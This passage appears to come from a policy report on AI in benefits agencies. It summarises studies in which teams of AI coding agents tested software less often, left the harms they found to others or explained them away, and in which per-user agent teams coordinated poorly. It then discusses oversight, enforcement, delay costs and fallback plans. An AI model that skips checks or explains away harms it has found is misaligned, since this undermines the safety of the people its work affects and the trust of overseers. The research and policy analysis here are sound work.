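In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A better model therefore doesn't reliably make a safer team, and how well one agent behaves is a poor guide to how several will behave together.

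The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, and when they found a problem, they more often left it to someone else or explained it away. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the difference fell to four points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence for the explanation on that task, although another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from transcripts. The link was much weaker for news recommendations.

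Peer review and group chats didn't reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the whole system's safety usually helped, and combining that with a written safety specification from the project manager worked most reliably. The experiments used only Claude models, and their scoring rewarded catching sepsis regardless of the downsides, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better balance between the two. Even so, the benefits agency could sensibly make one agent and one named official responsible for whether the final decision is right.

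*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a different arrangement, in which each agent in a team works for a different person. It compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

| Task | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user |
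|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent patients whose details arrive over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

In the budget task, a smaller share of agents took part when teams were larger. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of agents did something in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen. On group food orders and travel bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it often arrived after the order had been placed.

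The best remedy depended on the task. A team lead helped with the budget but made almost no difference to group orders when only the lead could check out. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped those orders much more. When the researchers reran orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 73% came out right with this rule, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. One shared agent is therefore a good default but not always the best arrangement.

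People claiming benefits might send their own AI agents to compete for a limited number of urgent interviews at a benefits agency. A single agent run by the agency could coordinate the interviews better, but claimants would have to trust the agency to treat them fairly. The agency could instead publish its priorities and require each claimant's agent to read the latest information before booking. Both arrangements could use the same model, so overseeing only the model would miss much of what determines the result.

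### Compliance on paper and weak enforcement

An organisation can produce every required document without making its system any safer. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. The chart doesn't show whether the people on it have the time or authority to overrule the AI. Completed forms still have some value, because an official who has signed off on a risk will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But they would be much more useful if agencies also had to publish test results, such as how many planted errors their caseworkers caught.

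Enforcement looks weak in both the European Union and the United States. Many of the European authorities meant to check these documents were not set up on time, and each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies. American agencies largely police themselves, and M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue an agency merely for ignoring it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that it "remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented".

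Claimants can use ordinary rights of appeal, which don't depend on an AI regulator. But appeals don't help people who give up without filing one. If the agency refused 30,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them wrongly, and one in ten of those wrongly refused claimants appealed, even a perfect appeals process would correct only 200 decisions. A random audit of 300 refusals would probably find about 20 mistakes, enough to show that something was wrong. If the regulator passed on incident reports, other agencies that use the same system could then learn of the problem.

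### The cost of waiting

Careful preparation also delays benefits to the public. If the AI system shortened the average wait by six weeks, a three-month assessment would make 25,000 claimants each wait six weeks longer, or 150,000 weeks in total. Suppose the assessment found a defect that would have led the system to wrongly refuse 2,000 people a year, leaving each without money for 26 weeks. It would take almost three years for the weeks without money that were avoided to equal the weeks of waiting that the assessment added. If the assessment found nothing, the claimants would have waited for no direct benefit.

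This objection is strong, and defenders of the rules should take it more seriously than they often do. The best reply is that an agency can do much of the assessment during a small pilot, which M-25-21 allows if the chief AI officer certifies the pilot. The agency could also use the AI to speed up clear approvals first, and have caseworkers decide possible refusals without seeing a recommendation. Many claimants would then get their money sooner, and caseworkers would still give their full attention to the decisions where mistakes hurt claimants most.

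### Changing suppliers

An agency that builds its procedures around one company's model may find it hard to switch. M-25-22 tells agencies to check for this risk before they buy and to consider whether they can move their data and connect other products. It also tells them to ensure that the parts they need to run and monitor a system stay available for as long as necessary. A contract can help with a price rise or a planned withdrawal, but it would not have kept Fable 5 online when the government shut it down in June.

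The agency needs a fallback in case its AI model becomes unavailable. During a 19-day shutdown, it would receive about 5,200 claims. If its staff could decide 40% of them by hand, about 3,100 would pile up. A second model could clear most of that backlog, but only if the agency had already tested it on old claims and trained staff to use it. Keeping a backup ready costs money every year, and the agency may never need it, so a small agency might do better to share one with others.

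The fallback also needs staff who can decide claims without AI. If nobody at the agency has done so for five years, staff will struggle to take over and will judge the AI's recommendations poorly. Having caseworkers decide a random 5% of claims without AI would keep them in practice and give the agency 5,000 decisions a year to compare with the system's. It would also preserve a little of the human labour that people worried about gradual disempowerment want the state to keep.
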